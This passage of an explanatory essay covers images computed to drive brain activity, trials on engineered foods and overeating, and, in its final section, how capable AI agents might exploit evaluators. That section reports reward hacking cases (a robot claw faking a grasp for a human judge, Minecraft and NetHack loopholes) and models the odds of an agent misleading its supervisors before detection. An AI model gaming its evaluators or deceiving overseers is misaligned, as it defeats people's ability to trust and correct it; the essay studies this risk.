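A change in activity at ten recording sites may not alter anything the animal sees or does. The inferior temporal cortex has about 10 million neurons, and the experiment didn't measure the monkeys' behaviour. The researchers suggest that many different states of this region may go with the same perception, which would explain how a picture could look unchanged and still provoke unusual activity. If so, strong control over some neurons may give little control over behaviour. They also suggest that such activity might affect connected regions, including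 the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain involved in emotion.

### Pictures that raise activity in the amygdala

In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) computed images meant to change activity in the human amygdala. They used a model that predicts brain activity from pictures, trained on scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. Their program searched the internal codes of an image generator, rather than setting pixels, for a picture that the model predicted would raise or lower amygdala activity. It started from photographs predicted to have almost no effect.

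The researchers then scanned six new people, who each saw 325 pictures twice. The pictures were of five kinds, with 65 of each: photographs predicted to raise activity most, to lower it most, or to leave it unchanged, and computed pictures designed to raise it or to lower it.

The computed pictures designed to raise activity raised it compared with the neutral photographs they started from (p < 0.001). Those designed to lower it had a lower average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088). Neither set differed significantly from the corresponding best natural photographs. Most of the pictures that raised activity showed human faces with strong expressions, often smiling or open-mouthed, and most of those that lowered it showed buildings and vehicles.

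These pictures were not supernormal stimuli, because they did not produce a stronger response than natural ones. The search showed that the amygdala responds to emotional faces, which researchers already knew, and the 72,000 photographs used for comparison contained many such faces. However, the test wasn't designed to find an extreme. The researchers stopped the search early to keep the pictures varied, and they used an average model instead of one fitted to each viewer. The generator also tends to produce pictures that look like photographs, which may rule out stranger images that a search over pixels could reach. The study had six participants, so its results generalize better to other pictures than to other people.

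Chen and colleagues also found that, according to the models, the best pictures for a given visual region differed between people. For the region that responds to faces, the best pictures for one person's model showed adult faces with bright, text-like graphics, while those for another's showed groups of adults interacting. A picture tailored to one viewer might therefore work less well on another. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses such differences, with images on the border between two of a network's categories, where people are likely to disagree.

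### What this attacker has that an orchid lacks

Orchid scents evolved through trials on real insects, one generation at a time, and the only feedback was the number of seeds produced. The program that altered the dog images could instead test changes on a surrogate model without limit, and each step of its search gave a direction for changing all 150,528 values at once.

Without a surrogate, an experimenter would have to get those directions from people. Testing one value at a time would take at least 150,528 comparisons for a single step. Each comparison would need thousands of judgements, because one value affects a person's answer far less than the 2-point bias that already takes 4,900 judgements to detect. The surrogate makes the search possible, but how closely it resembles human vision limits how well the resulting images work. Changing only the surrogate, from an ordinary network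 to a hardened one, raised the effect from almost nothing to 90%.

The program also set every pixel, and viewers saw the images as digital files on a screen, so the images didn't have to work in print or from a different angle. They did work under some variation in viewing conditions, since the 119 people recruited online used their own screens, whereas the people in 2018 sat in a fixed chair 61 centimetres from a laboratory monitor.

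The program has no direct access to the viewer's brain. It can't calculate how a particular person's neurons will respond, and in most of these experiments it received no feedback from that person. Experiments with monkeys came closest to removing this limit, but only by implanting electrodes and showing each animal thousands of photographs beforehand.

Some recent searches learn from the viewer during the experiment. In *MAME* (2025), a server generates images, a person judges in a web browser whether each can be told apart from a reference picture, and the program uses the answers to choose the next images. *MindPilot* (2026) steers an image generator with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Both kinds of feedback are slower and noisier than a gradient, but they come from the actual target, just as a deceptive orchid's feedback comes from its pollinators.

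Everyday viewing presents a further obstacle because each picture needs its own alteration. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues used their model to look for a single alteration that would push the monkeys' neurons the same way whatever picture it was added to, and the predicted effect was generally zero. The program must therefore have the picture before the viewer sees it, which is easy for a photograph or film prepared in advance. The researchers suggest delivering alterations through augmented-reality glasses, but as the wearer looked around a room, the program would have to finish before the eyes moved on. The eyes rest on one spot for about 200 milliseconds, and the program in the monkey experiments typically took 5,000 steps per image.

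## Engineered foods and overeating

Companies that design snacks, sauces and soft drinks can test them directly on people, whereas the programs that computed misleading images mostly had to use a substitute for human vision. Food developers can taste each prototype themselves and hire a panel to rate it. The ratings depend on human appetite, which normally steers people towards nourishment. Many writers argue that companies have found foods that appeal to people far more than their nutritional value warrants, and some call these foods supernormal stimuli.

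### How developers find a recipe

Howard Moskowitz, a food scientist and market researcher who helped to create Prego spaghetti sauces, began with experiments on sugar water. He told Retro Report that he gave people about eight solutions of different strengths and asked them to rate how sweet each one tasted and how much they liked it. Liking rose with the amount of sugar up to a peak, known as the *bliss point*, and then fell.

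Moskowitz then varied several ingredients at once, which matters because the best amount of one can depend on another. Take an invented dessert with s grams of sugar and f grams of fat in every 100 grams, and suppose that a panel's average liking, out of 100, follows

L = 20 + 8s − 0.4s² + 4f − 0.4f² + 0.2sf.

The best amount of sugar without fat is 10 grams, and the best amount of fat without sugar is 5 grams. A developer who combined these amounts would score 80. Because the last term makes sugar and fat improve each other, the highest score is actually 84, at 12 grams of sugar and 8 of fat. Sugar supplies about 4 kilocalories (kcal) per gram and fat about 9, so the two ingredients supply 120 kcal in the highest-scoring recipe and 85 in the first one. That is 41% more energy and 4 more points of liking. The formula doesn't include energy, so the search does nothing to limit it.

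A real developer doesn't know the formula, and usually estimates it by making a set of recipes, collecting ratings and fitting a curved surface to them. For k ingredients, this surface has (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 coefficients, so five ingredients need at least 21 recipes. Testing every combination of five levels of each would take 3,125. The textbook chapter *Response Surface Methodology and Consumer-Driven Product Optimization* (2017) says that companies' reactions to the method have been mixed, probably more for emotional reasons than because they doubt its usefulness, so it would be wrong to assume that every packaged food was developed this way.

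In real panels, liking peaks at an intermediate intensity for some ingredients but not all. *Relationships between Intensity and Liking for Chemosensory Stimuli in Food Models* reports ratings of four versions of several foods. As one food became saltier, average liking peaked at 60.8 in the second version and fell to 39.3 in the fourth. In another, liking rose with sweetness, from 42.0 in the first version to 64.5 in the last, so the peak may lie beyond the range tested.

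Averages also hide differences between people. In *Phenol-Rich Food Acceptability*, a chocolate pudding with 119 grams of sugar per kilogram had the widest appeal, but one group of tasters was equally content with 83 grams. Moskowitz found groups of bliss points instead of one, so his answer was to sell several recipes. Prego went from three or four sauces to 37.

The peak of a liking curve shows which version of a recipe tasters like most. A cook who tastes a soup and adds a little salt is looking for the same thing, so the peak isn't evidence that a food exploits evolved judgement. The curve also doesn't show that people like that version more than a ripe peach, or that they will eat too much of it. Moskowitz denies that his method makes food addictive and says that it "just makes it delicious".

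### What sales add

Sales are a second kind of feedback. A product-development textbook published by NZIFST, New Zealand's institute of food science, advises developers to tune flavour and texture, then test whether people accept the whole product. Truthdig's *How the Junk-Food Industry Is Getting You Addicted to Its Products* recounts that Dr Pepper hired Moskowitz after a drink called Red Fusion failed, and that his model covered colour and packaging as well as syrup.

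Sales figures take longer to gather than taste-test results and are harder to interpret, since a product may sell because it is cheap, convenient or well advertised. But they measure what the company wants, and competition favours products that sell more, much as natural selection favours plants that leave more seeds. *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* (Moss, 2013) describes companies fighting for "stomach share", the amount of a customer's digestive space that one company can win. It also describes a private meeting in 1999 where the heads of America's largest food companies discussed rising obesity. Executives can therefore know about the harm and still be under pressure to keep the recipes that sell.

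### Sweetness without energy, and energy without fullness

Sweetness usually indicates sugar, and so energy, but low-calorie sweeteners provide the taste with almost no energy. Sucralose activates the same receptors on the tongue as sugar but is roughly 600 times as sweet by weight. About 0.06 grams can therefore replace the 35 grams of sugar in a can of soft drink, removing about 140 kcal while keeping the drink similarly sweet.

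Whether this harms anyone depends on what the drinker wants. Someone trying to lose weight can use sweetness without energy to exploit their own sense of taste on purpose. The body also judges a drink by more than its taste. In animals, sugar and fat that reach the gut prompt a lasting release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and reward. There is less evidence in people. *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (Darcey, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study of 19 adults that reported no significant overall difference in dopamine response between drinks containing glucose and sucralose.

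Some snacks may create the opposite mismatch, supplying energy without the usual sensations of eating it. In Popular Science's *Why You Can't Stop Eating Cheetos* (2013), the food scientist Steven Witherly describes "vanishing caloric density". He says that when a cheese puff melts quickly in the mouth, the brain concludes it contains no calories, and "you can just keep eating it forever". This was his opinion, but later trials of eating speed support a milder version of it.

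### Five hundred extra kilocalories

Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) ran the first randomised trial of whether industrial foods make people eat more, reported in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*. They classified foods with NOVA, which sorts them into four groups by the nature, extent and purpose of their processing. Foods in the most processed group, called *ultra-processed*, are mostly industrial formulations of cheap ingredients and additives. Examples include sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread.

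Twenty adults lived for 28 days in a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health. They spent two weeks on a diet that got more than 80% of its calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet with none, in random order. The researchers offered each person about twice the energy they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals served on the two diets contained similar amounts of energy, carbohydrate, fat, sugar, salt and fibre.

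People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on it and lost 0.9 kg on the other diet. Body fat accounted for about 0.7 kg of this 1.8 kg difference, which is close to what an extra 508 kcal a day should produce over two weeks. Much of the rest was probably water, because people also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet.

The excess varied. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal a day, and in the second week the gap between the diets was 459 kcal. Participants also spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured their metabolism, where they ate a fixed menu served only on those days. There they ate almost the same amount on both diets, 2,651 and 2,627 kcal. The effect therefore seems to depend on which processed foods people get, or on where they eat them.

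In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) tested 55 adults in their own homes in England. All were overweight or obese, and 50 were women. The researchers delivered all the participants' food for two eight-week periods, with a four-week break between them. One diet consisted mainly of ultra-processed products, such as reformulated ready meals and breakfast cereals, and the other of minimally processed food. Both followed the British government's advice on healthy eating.

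People lost weight on both diets, an average of 2.06% on the minimally processed one and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. Before the trial, they got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food, so the ultra-processed diet made what they ate more nutritious without much change in how processed it was. A largely ultra-processed diet evidently doesn't have to cause weight gain, but the minimally processed diet led to about one kilogram more weight loss in eight weeks.

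Ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one. Participants also rated the minimally processed diet lower for flavour, delivery and preparation. The trial relied on self-reported food intake, and participants lost less weight on whichever diet came second.

### Do people like these foods more?

If ultra-processed foods were supernormal stimuli, as the striped rod was for gull chicks, people should respond to them more strongly than to ordinary food. Hall's participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant and familiar, and didn't report feeling less full on the ultra-processed one. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* concludes that the trial didn't confirm that "hyperpalatability", an unnaturally high sensory appeal, caused the extra eating.

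That conclusion assumes that a rating captures how strongly a food attracts someone, which *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward* (2018) gives reason to doubt. According to Corewell Health, people in a brain scanner saw photographs of familiar snacks and bid real money for the chance to eat them. The snacks were high in carbohydrate, such as lollipops, high in fat, such as cheese, or high in both, such as cookies. People bid more for the snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for others that were equally familiar, caloric and well liked. Brain areas involved in valuing rewards also responded more to the combination.

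Two foods can get the same rating even when people want one of them more. Similarly, *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats* found that rats with plenty of ordinary food ate as much of a mixture of fat and carbohydrate as they did of potato chips, but neither fat nor carbohydrate alone had this effect.

Dana Small, who worked on the auction study, said that foods high in both fat and carbohydrate don't exist in nature. If so, the standard explanation for supernormal stimuli would apply, since selection could never have corrected an excessive liking for these foods. But milk contains a good deal of both, and every mammal starts life drinking it. A taste for the mixture may therefore be an old and useful preference that cookies also satisfy, rather than an accident of the nervous system.

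Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, found the effect again in people of healthy weight but not in people with overweight or obesity. This counts against using the effect to explain obesity, although a long history of eating such foods might have changed how those people respond. A higher bid for one snack also doesn't show that the buyer will keep eating when full.

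### Density and speed

A more ordinary explanation is that the ultra-processed meals had more energy in each mouthful. Hall's team matched the two diets for energy density only by counting the drinks they used to carry fibre supplements. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed meals 1.06, so someone who ate the same weight of both would have taken in about 85% more energy from the ultra-processed meals. Hall's participants took in about a fifth more, so they made up for most of the difference in density but not all.

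Jeff Brunstrom, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues reanalysed the meals. HealthDay's *People on Unprocessed Diet Eat More Food But Fewer Calories* (2026) reports that unprocessed meals weighed 57% more because participants chose plenty of fruit and vegetables. These meals also had a less even balance of fat and carbohydrate, which fits the auction result.

Brunstrom's team thinks people were unknowingly seeking vitamins and minerals. Unprocessed meals of meat, pasta and cream would have given them too few of these, while processed foods often have added vitamins. Newsmax's *Eating Whole Foods Allows More Food, Less Calories* (2026) gives the example of vitamin A, which came mostly from carrots on the unprocessed diet, while the richest sources on the ultra-processed diet were French toast sticks and pancakes. If the idea is right, fortification separates vitamins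 from vegetables much as sucralose separates sweetness from sugar. But the team devised this analysis after the trial, using the same 20 people. The participants may have eaten fruit and vegetables simply because they liked them.

Hall's participants also ate faster on the ultra-processed diet, by about 7 grams a minute, perhaps because the food was softer. Fullness takes time to develop, so a fast eater can eat more before feeling full. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested this by comparing two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed. One had textures that people eat quickly, and the other had textures that take more chewing. The diets had the same energy density and portion sizes, and people liked them about equally. Forty-one adults in the Netherlands ate each diet for two weeks and took in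 369 kcal a day less on the slower one.

That difference is nearly three-quarters the size of Hall's, although every meal plan was ultra-processed. The comparison is rough because the participants and foods were different. The diets in Forde's trial also differed in fat, which supplied 33% of the energy in the fast diet and 22% in the slow one. This made the fast diet closer to the even mix of fat and carbohydrate that attracted high bids. Forde and colleagues report that differences in macronutrients didn't account for the result, but a trial that matched fat on every menu would give a clearer answer.

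Another trial did the opposite, varying the processing while holding energy density constant. SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat* reports that researchers at Virginia Tech gave 27 people aged 18 to 25 two diets, one with 81% of its calories from ultra-processed food and one with none. They also matched the diets on 21 other characteristics. After two weeks on each diet, participants could eat freely from a buffet, and overall they ate no more after the ultra-processed diet. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more, but a difference in a subgroup of such a small trial could easily be due to chance.

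| Trial | Diets | What the researchers matched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, 20 people | Ultra-processed or unprocessed | Energy and main nutrients served, but not the density of solid food | 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet |
| Dicken and colleagues, 55 people | Ultra-processed or minimally processed | National dietary guidance | Weight loss on both, about twice as large on the minimally processed diet |
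| Forde and colleagues, 41 people | Ultra-processed, eaten fast or slowly | Liking, portion size and energy density | 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet |
| Virginia Tech, 27 people | Ultra-processed or none | 22 characteristics, including energy density | No overall difference at a later buffet |

In the Virginia Tech trial, researchers fixed the portions during each diet and only afterwards measured how much people chose to eat. The results are evidence that two weeks of ultra-processed food doesn't leave most people with a larger appetite, but the trial didn't test whether people overeat such food when they can eat as much as they like.

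Together, the trials support energy density and eating speed more than exceptional attractiveness as the main cause of overeating at a meal. Density and speed can still exploit evolved judgement, because people judge how much they have eaten partly by its weight and by how long they chew, and soft, dense food provides fewer of those cues per calorie. A processed meal may need only ordinary ratings for pleasure and fullness while supplying more energy than they indicate, much as the cuckoo chick succeeds with an ordinary score from its hosts. On this view, the exploit acts mainly on the signals that end a meal, so calling the food supernormal puts the emphasis in the wrong place.

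### Price and availability

Hall's participants ate for free, so price can't explain their extra 508 kcal a day. Outside the ward, price probably matters a great deal. At a local supermarket, the ingredients for a week of meals at 2,000 kcal a day cost $106 for the ultra-processed diet and $151 for the unprocessed one. A household could therefore buy about 42% more energy for the same money by choosing the ultra-processed meals, which also keep longer and take less time to prepare.

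*From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, a conceptual analysis, argues that a full explanation must include pricing and marketing as well as the properties of the food. It also describes ultra-processed foods as an extension of a long history of people modifying what they eat, "not a categorical break". The trials can't show how much each factor contributes to obesity in a population. They have included only about 10 to 55 people each and lasted from two days to eight weeks, according to the review *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*.

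### Milkshakes and dopamine

Some claim that engineered foods not only cause overeating but also act on the brain like addictive drugs. *Ultra-Processed Foods and Metabolic Dysfunction*, a position paper from an Italian association of clinical nutritionists, states that these foods overstimulate the brain's dopamine pathway and so reduce its sensitivity to reward.

Darcey and colleagues tested part of this claim with the method researchers use to study drugs. They injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors and used a scanner to measure how much attached. Dopamine released by the brain displaces some of the tracer, which lowers the reading. Fifty adults had one scan after fasting overnight. They then drank a 418 kcal milkshake high in fat and sugar and had a second scan starting half an hour after the first sip.

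The average reading was 2.9 both times. Stimulant drugs typically lower it by 10% to 20%, so the milkshake's effect was probably much smaller. The food could still be addictive, since nicotine is addictive and lowers the reading by only about 5%, which some studies have failed to detect. A smaller pilot study by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, did find a response. Darcey and colleagues suspect that such findings from small groups are false positives.

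Responses also varied widely between people. People whose scans showed dopamine release liked the milkshake more and wanted more of it. Those with larger responses in some brain areas later ate more cookies from a buffet, but the correlations were weak and the researchers tested for many. The study excluded anyone with a history of disordered eating or addiction, so it may have left out the people whom the comparison with drugs fits best.

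### How people resist

Fullness is the oldest defence against overeating, but it is incomplete. The secondary analysis *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* used the meals from Hall's trial to argue that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals, contrary to the view that they eat a similar amount however energy-dense the food is. Intake on Hall's ultra-processed diet also fell over two weeks, which suggests some adjustment. But *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, an 11-day trial, found that people did not eat more later to compensate when slow-eating textures had reduced their intake. Its discussion also notes that people adjust poorly when researchers secretly change a meal's energy density.

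According to the review *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life*, children learn how sweet and salty food should be, so a child brought up on sweet products may come to expect sweetness. Adults' cravings can also change with diet. After eight weeks on Dicken's minimally processed diet, people reported fewer savoury cravings and more control over them than after eight weeks on the ultra-processed diet, even though they had lost more weight.

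Knowing that a snack is easy to overeat doesn't make it less tempting, just as knowing about an illusion doesn't make two discs look equal. But it lets people plan, by not buying the snack or by weighing out a portion. Few manage this consistently. Dicken and colleagues note that fewer than 0.1% of British adults follow all of the official dietary advice, and that 14 government strategies on obesity in England since 1992 have had little success.

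Labels give shoppers some information they can't get from taste. British packets often carry coloured marks for fat, sugar and salt, with red for high levels. Dicken's ultra-processed diet included many products with green and amber marks or health claims, but people still lost less weight on it than on the minimally processed diet. The marks don't cover texture or eating speed, so a company can improve a product's label without changing some of the properties that lead people to eat more of it.

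Appetite-reducing drugs change how the eater judges food instead of changing the food. Semaglutide and similar drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal, and make people feel full sooner and for longer. They work whatever recipe a company comes up with, whereas willpower may not. They also reduce the appetite for nourishing food, so patients have to take more care over what they eat, much as a bird that becomes stricter about which eggs it accepts risks throwing out its own.

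Companies could also change what they search for. Forde's trial shows that choosing different textures can cut intake by hundreds of kilocalories a day without making the food less pleasant. In the dessert example, a developer who subtracted one point of liking for every 5 kcal would choose the recipe with 10 grams of sugar and 5 of fat, giving up 4 points of liking to save 35 kcal. Hall and colleagues consider it unclear whether reformulation could remove the harm while keeping the taste and convenience. It could also reduce sales, because customers who fill up sooner may buy less.

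## What the cases imply about exploits found by capable AI agents

Food companies can test each recipe on the people who will eat it, and some of their products lead people to overeat. A capable AI agent, a program that plans and acts towards a goal, could also run tests on people and work out why a test had failed. Some writers on AI risk expect such agents to find exploits that nobody has thought of, even if they can only move a robot arm, spend money or send messages.

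### The argument in steps

The reasoning has four steps:

1. Evolution or training corrects an evaluator's mistakes only on the inputs it meets. Large mistakes can remain outside that range.
2. Searchers with little control over the inputs have found such mistakes anyway. Natural selection produced orchid scents without foresight, and Tinbergen and Perdeck found the striped rod with models and paint.
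3. A capable agent would search better. It could build a model of its target, learn from other searchers' failures and compare many options before acting.
4. Having to act through the physical world will therefore not, by itself, keep exploits out of the agent's reach.

The first two steps concern whether the reachable set contains an exploit, and the third concerns whether the agent would find it.

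The cases imply that a capable agent could exploit some evaluators in some ways, not that it could get any response it liked from any person. A cuckoo chick can make reed warblers bring it as much food as they would bring a whole brood, but it can't make them do anything they wouldn't do for their own young. The argument also gives no estimate of how large the effect would be. The Ebbinghaus circles, for example, change the apparent size of a disc by only about 4%.

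### Candy bars and ice cream

*Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, applies the idea of supernormal stimuli to modern products. Yudkowsky wrote that a candy bar matches taste buds from a hunter-gatherer past at "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset". He treats the market as a process that searches for such stimuli. If a company can make a game 5% more addictive, it may take half of a competitor's customers, so companies keep competing past the point where the product harms people. There is less market pressure to make food healthy, because people can't taste healthfulness. People can refuse the candy bar, but Yudkowsky argues that willpower is limited and evolved to deal with weaker temptations.

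Alignment Forum's *Superstimuli*, a short reference page, defines superstimuli as modern inventions that satisfy desires better than anything in the ancestral environment could, while damaging survival, reproduction or other important goals. Tinbergen's striped rod would not qualify because the chicks lost only a few minutes.

Yudkowsky's premise that a candy bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in the ancestral environment is wrong as stated. Honey is about 82% sugar and pure animal fat is all fat, so an equal mixture of the two would be 41% sugar and 50% fat, more than twice as much of each as ice cream contains. His argument needs only some untested property, which could be the texture, the coldness or the constant supply. But the mistake shows how easily people misidentify which property makes an exploit effective, as they did with the length and thinness of the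 striped rod.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use food for a different purpose in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to argue that nobody can predict what an AI will want. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as saying that we can infer little about what a mind will want in new conditions from knowing that selection or training produced it, and that it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or sucralose. Soares made the same comparison on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that enjoying sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but that improved technology turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one.

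In this analogy the AI is the eater. Training might give it preferences that it can at first satisfy only by being helpful. Once it is more capable, it might find its own version of sucralose, something that satisfies those preferences without helping anyone.

In the book's thought experiment, aliens who know which nutrients humans evolved to crave predict that people will want bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and fail to predict ice cream. The blog post *And it was surprisingly good* describes serving rendered bear fat this way to about ten people. Six of them rated it and, from memory, ice cream. Both foods averaged 8.5 out of 10, with three people preferring ice cream, two preferring bear fat and one undecided. The tasters had volunteered to try bear fat, so their scores are weak evidence of how other people would rate it.

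A reply to the post made a better objection. Cows are easier to farm than bears, and people digest fat mixed with water, as in cream, more easily than pure fat, so aliens who studied such practical matters could have got as far as predicting cream and plant sugar. Others answered that such explanations are easy to find once the answer is known. This dispute matters less for predicting whether an agent could exploit people than for predicting an AI's preferences, because an agent that can test its ideas doesn't need a theory. Moskowitz, for example, found bliss points by asking people to taste things.

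The food analogy also leaves out that developers can invent unfamiliar situations, see how a model behaves in them and train it again. Natural selection could not test a preference for sugar in advance against a world with supermarkets. Such testing and retraining helps only with the situations the developer thinks of, just as adversarial training protects a classifier mainly against the kinds of change included in the training.

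### Two evaluators within an agent's reach

An agent might exploit the person who judges its work or its own *value model*, a learned component that scores possible plans so the agent can choose between them. Physical limits affect these two evaluators very differently.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, many of them several years old. In one from 2017, a program was learning to grasp objects with a robot claw. Instead of a score from the task itself, it relied on the judgement of a person who watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to success. The program learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding the object. The program could only move the claw, but that was enough to mislead the person, because they saw the scene from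 a single viewpoint.

An agent that searches for plans that score highly on its own value model can exploit that model without building anything physical. It imagines and scores one plan after another inside a computer, so its search is close to that of an input-space attacker, limited only by what it can imagine. Physical limits apply only afterwards, when the agent carries out the highest-scoring plan and the result turns out to be worthless.

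A 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, also in the collection, shows something close to this. They trained a program to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a small controller to play inside the imitation. The controller found a way of moving that kept the imitation's monsters from ever firing, and if a fireball began to form, its movements made the fireball disappear. They wrote that such a policy looks good in the learned model but fails in the real game, usually because it visits situations where the model is wrong. The faulty component here was a model of the game rather than a value model, and the controller could see the imitation's internal state, which a player of the real game can't. But a search against a learned value model could go wrong in the same way.

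An invented example illustrates the effect of more search. Suppose the worth u of each plan follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The value model's score v is u plus an error from the same distribution. One plan in 10,000 is an exploit, with a score of 10 and a worth of 0. The agent carries out whichever plan scores highest.

| Plans considered | Chance of meeting an exploit | Average worth of the choice without an exploit | Average worth overall |
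|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 3.4 | 0 |

Ordinary scoring errors make the agent too optimistic, since on average the plan it picks is worth only half its score. Searching more plans still leads to better choices as long as none of them is an exploit. Rare, very large errors reverse this benefit, so an agent that compared a million plans would do worse than one that compared a hundred.

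### Agents that don't look for the highest score

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a series of essays in 2022 to the assumption that an agent must choose in this way. Suppose a mother wants her child to work hard at school. If the child cares about working hard, an imperfect idea of hard work does little damage, but a child who cares about doing whatever the mother would rate as hard work has a reason to look for ways to fool her. Turner argues that developers should avoid building the second kind of agent, and that an agent can be intelligent without being of that kind.

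On his account, an agent's values also influence which plans it thinks of. Someone who wants to stay healthy doesn't search the world for the snack they would find hardest to resist, and would avoid such a snack if they heard of one. Similarly, an agent that cared about a clean kitchen would have no interest in a plan that only made it believe the kitchen was clean. Its values would have to be right only about the plans it considered. In the invented example, this would be like stopping at a hundred plans, except that the agent would also tend to leave out the exploits.

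An account in Dharna and colleagues' collection gives this some support. OpenAI researchers trained a program on videos of people playing Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools, and then rewarded it for obtaining items. If a player clicked an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory at the right moment, the item appeared without any crafting. The player couldn't use the item, but it still earned the reward. The program learned this trick and didn't even get as far as making a pickaxe. A version trained only on the first few minutes of people's games, when players make basic tools properly, didn't have this problem. The researchers attributed this to its stronger habit of crafting in the normal way, which carried it past the glitch. A system's existing habits can therefore affect which exploits it comes across.

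The same account also limits Turner's reply. The first Minecraft program didn't need to plan a deception, because training reinforced whatever brought a reward. Training can therefore find an exploit even if the finished agent considers few plans. Developers also have a reason to let agents search further, because results improve up to a point, and they can't tell from a rising score whether the plans are getting better or the agent has found an exploit. Turner's argument also gives more reason to expect that an agent won't exploit its own evaluator than that it won't exploit a human judge. If people reward a system for work that only looks good, they may train it to care about how the work looks.

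### Counting the survivors

The second step of the argument relies on cases where the exploit worked. About 1% of bird species (roughly 100 of 11,000) are brood parasites, and 1–2% of orchid species (several hundred of some 28,000) sexually deceive insects. Unsuccessful deceivers left no comparable record, because a brood parasite has no descendants if hosts throw out all its eggs.

These percentages don't measure how often attempts fail. Most birds raise their own young well enough and have never come close to parasitism, so they can't count as failures. Brood parasitism seems to have evolved about seven times in birds. If 14 lineages had begun to evolve it, half would have succeeded, and if 7,000 had, only 0.1% would have. We can't tell from the list of living species which figure is closer to the truth.

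Success rates from experiments with a fixed set of attempts are more informative, and they vary widely. Published methods for hiding road signs from cameras worked in 2 of 30 combinations on commercial cars, while pictures computed on a hardened network got people to choose the intended wrong animal about 60% of the time. The picture experiment had a good surrogate for human vision and control over every pixel, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the difference comes from physical limits.

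The animal cases are therefore good evidence that a slow, blind process can exploit errors in some evaluators' judgement, but poor evidence of how many evaluators have such errors or how likely it is that a particular agent could exploit a particular person.

### Attempts that someone may notice

Evolution had advantages that an AI agent might lack. Each cuckoo egg is tested on a real host, and natural selection can act on the results for thousands of generations. A rejected egg doesn't stop other cuckoos from laying, but if an agent tries to mislead its supervisors and fails, they may shut it down.

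Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, alerts a supervisor with probability d, and otherwise fails without consequences. An agent that keeps trying will succeed before alerting the supervisor with probability s/(s + d). If s is 1% and d is 5%, that probability is one in six. Practising first on a surrogate model might raise s to 20%, which, with d unchanged, would raise the probability to 80% without any extra attempts on the real target. The gain depends on how well the surrogate matches the target. Hardened networks were fairly good surrogates for human viewers, but public models were poor ones for the commercial cars.

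Better search can also find exploits that weaker searchers missed. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained a program on NetHack, an old dungeon game, to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods. But the program usually stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Monsters then changed appearance at every step, and sooner or later one beside the player looked like the Oracle, which was all the scoring rule checked. Dharna and colleagues report that earlier programs in the same game had not found this loophole, and that the researchers suspected theirs had explored more deeply. But it explored over many games without being penalised for failed ones, so the result doesn't show that an agent could find such a loophole in a few attempts.

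The NetHack program exploited a rule in software, but in an older case from the same collection, a search used physical effects that its designers had not considered. In 2002, Bird and Layzell let an evolutionary program choose the connections between transistors on a real circuit board. They wanted an oscillator with a steady signal at 25,000 cycles a second, and left out the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. One circuit scored almost perfectly without oscillating stably. Its wiring acted as an aerial, and it amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The scoring rule sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signal was steady enough for that long.

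This search had more to exploit because it used real hardware, whereas a simple simulation would have left out the radio waves. In the fourth step of the argument, the physical world is only a restriction, but anything in it that affects the score can become part of the reachable set. The circuit relied on the signals in one room, though, and would probably have failed if someone had switched the computers off. Its evaluator was a simple formula that did not recheck results, so the case shows little about how easily a physical search could mislead a person.

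### Persuasion through a text box

In a text conversation, an AI agent can influence a person only through its choice of words, and the person can stop reading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI models could be within these limits, in four experiments with 6,923 people.

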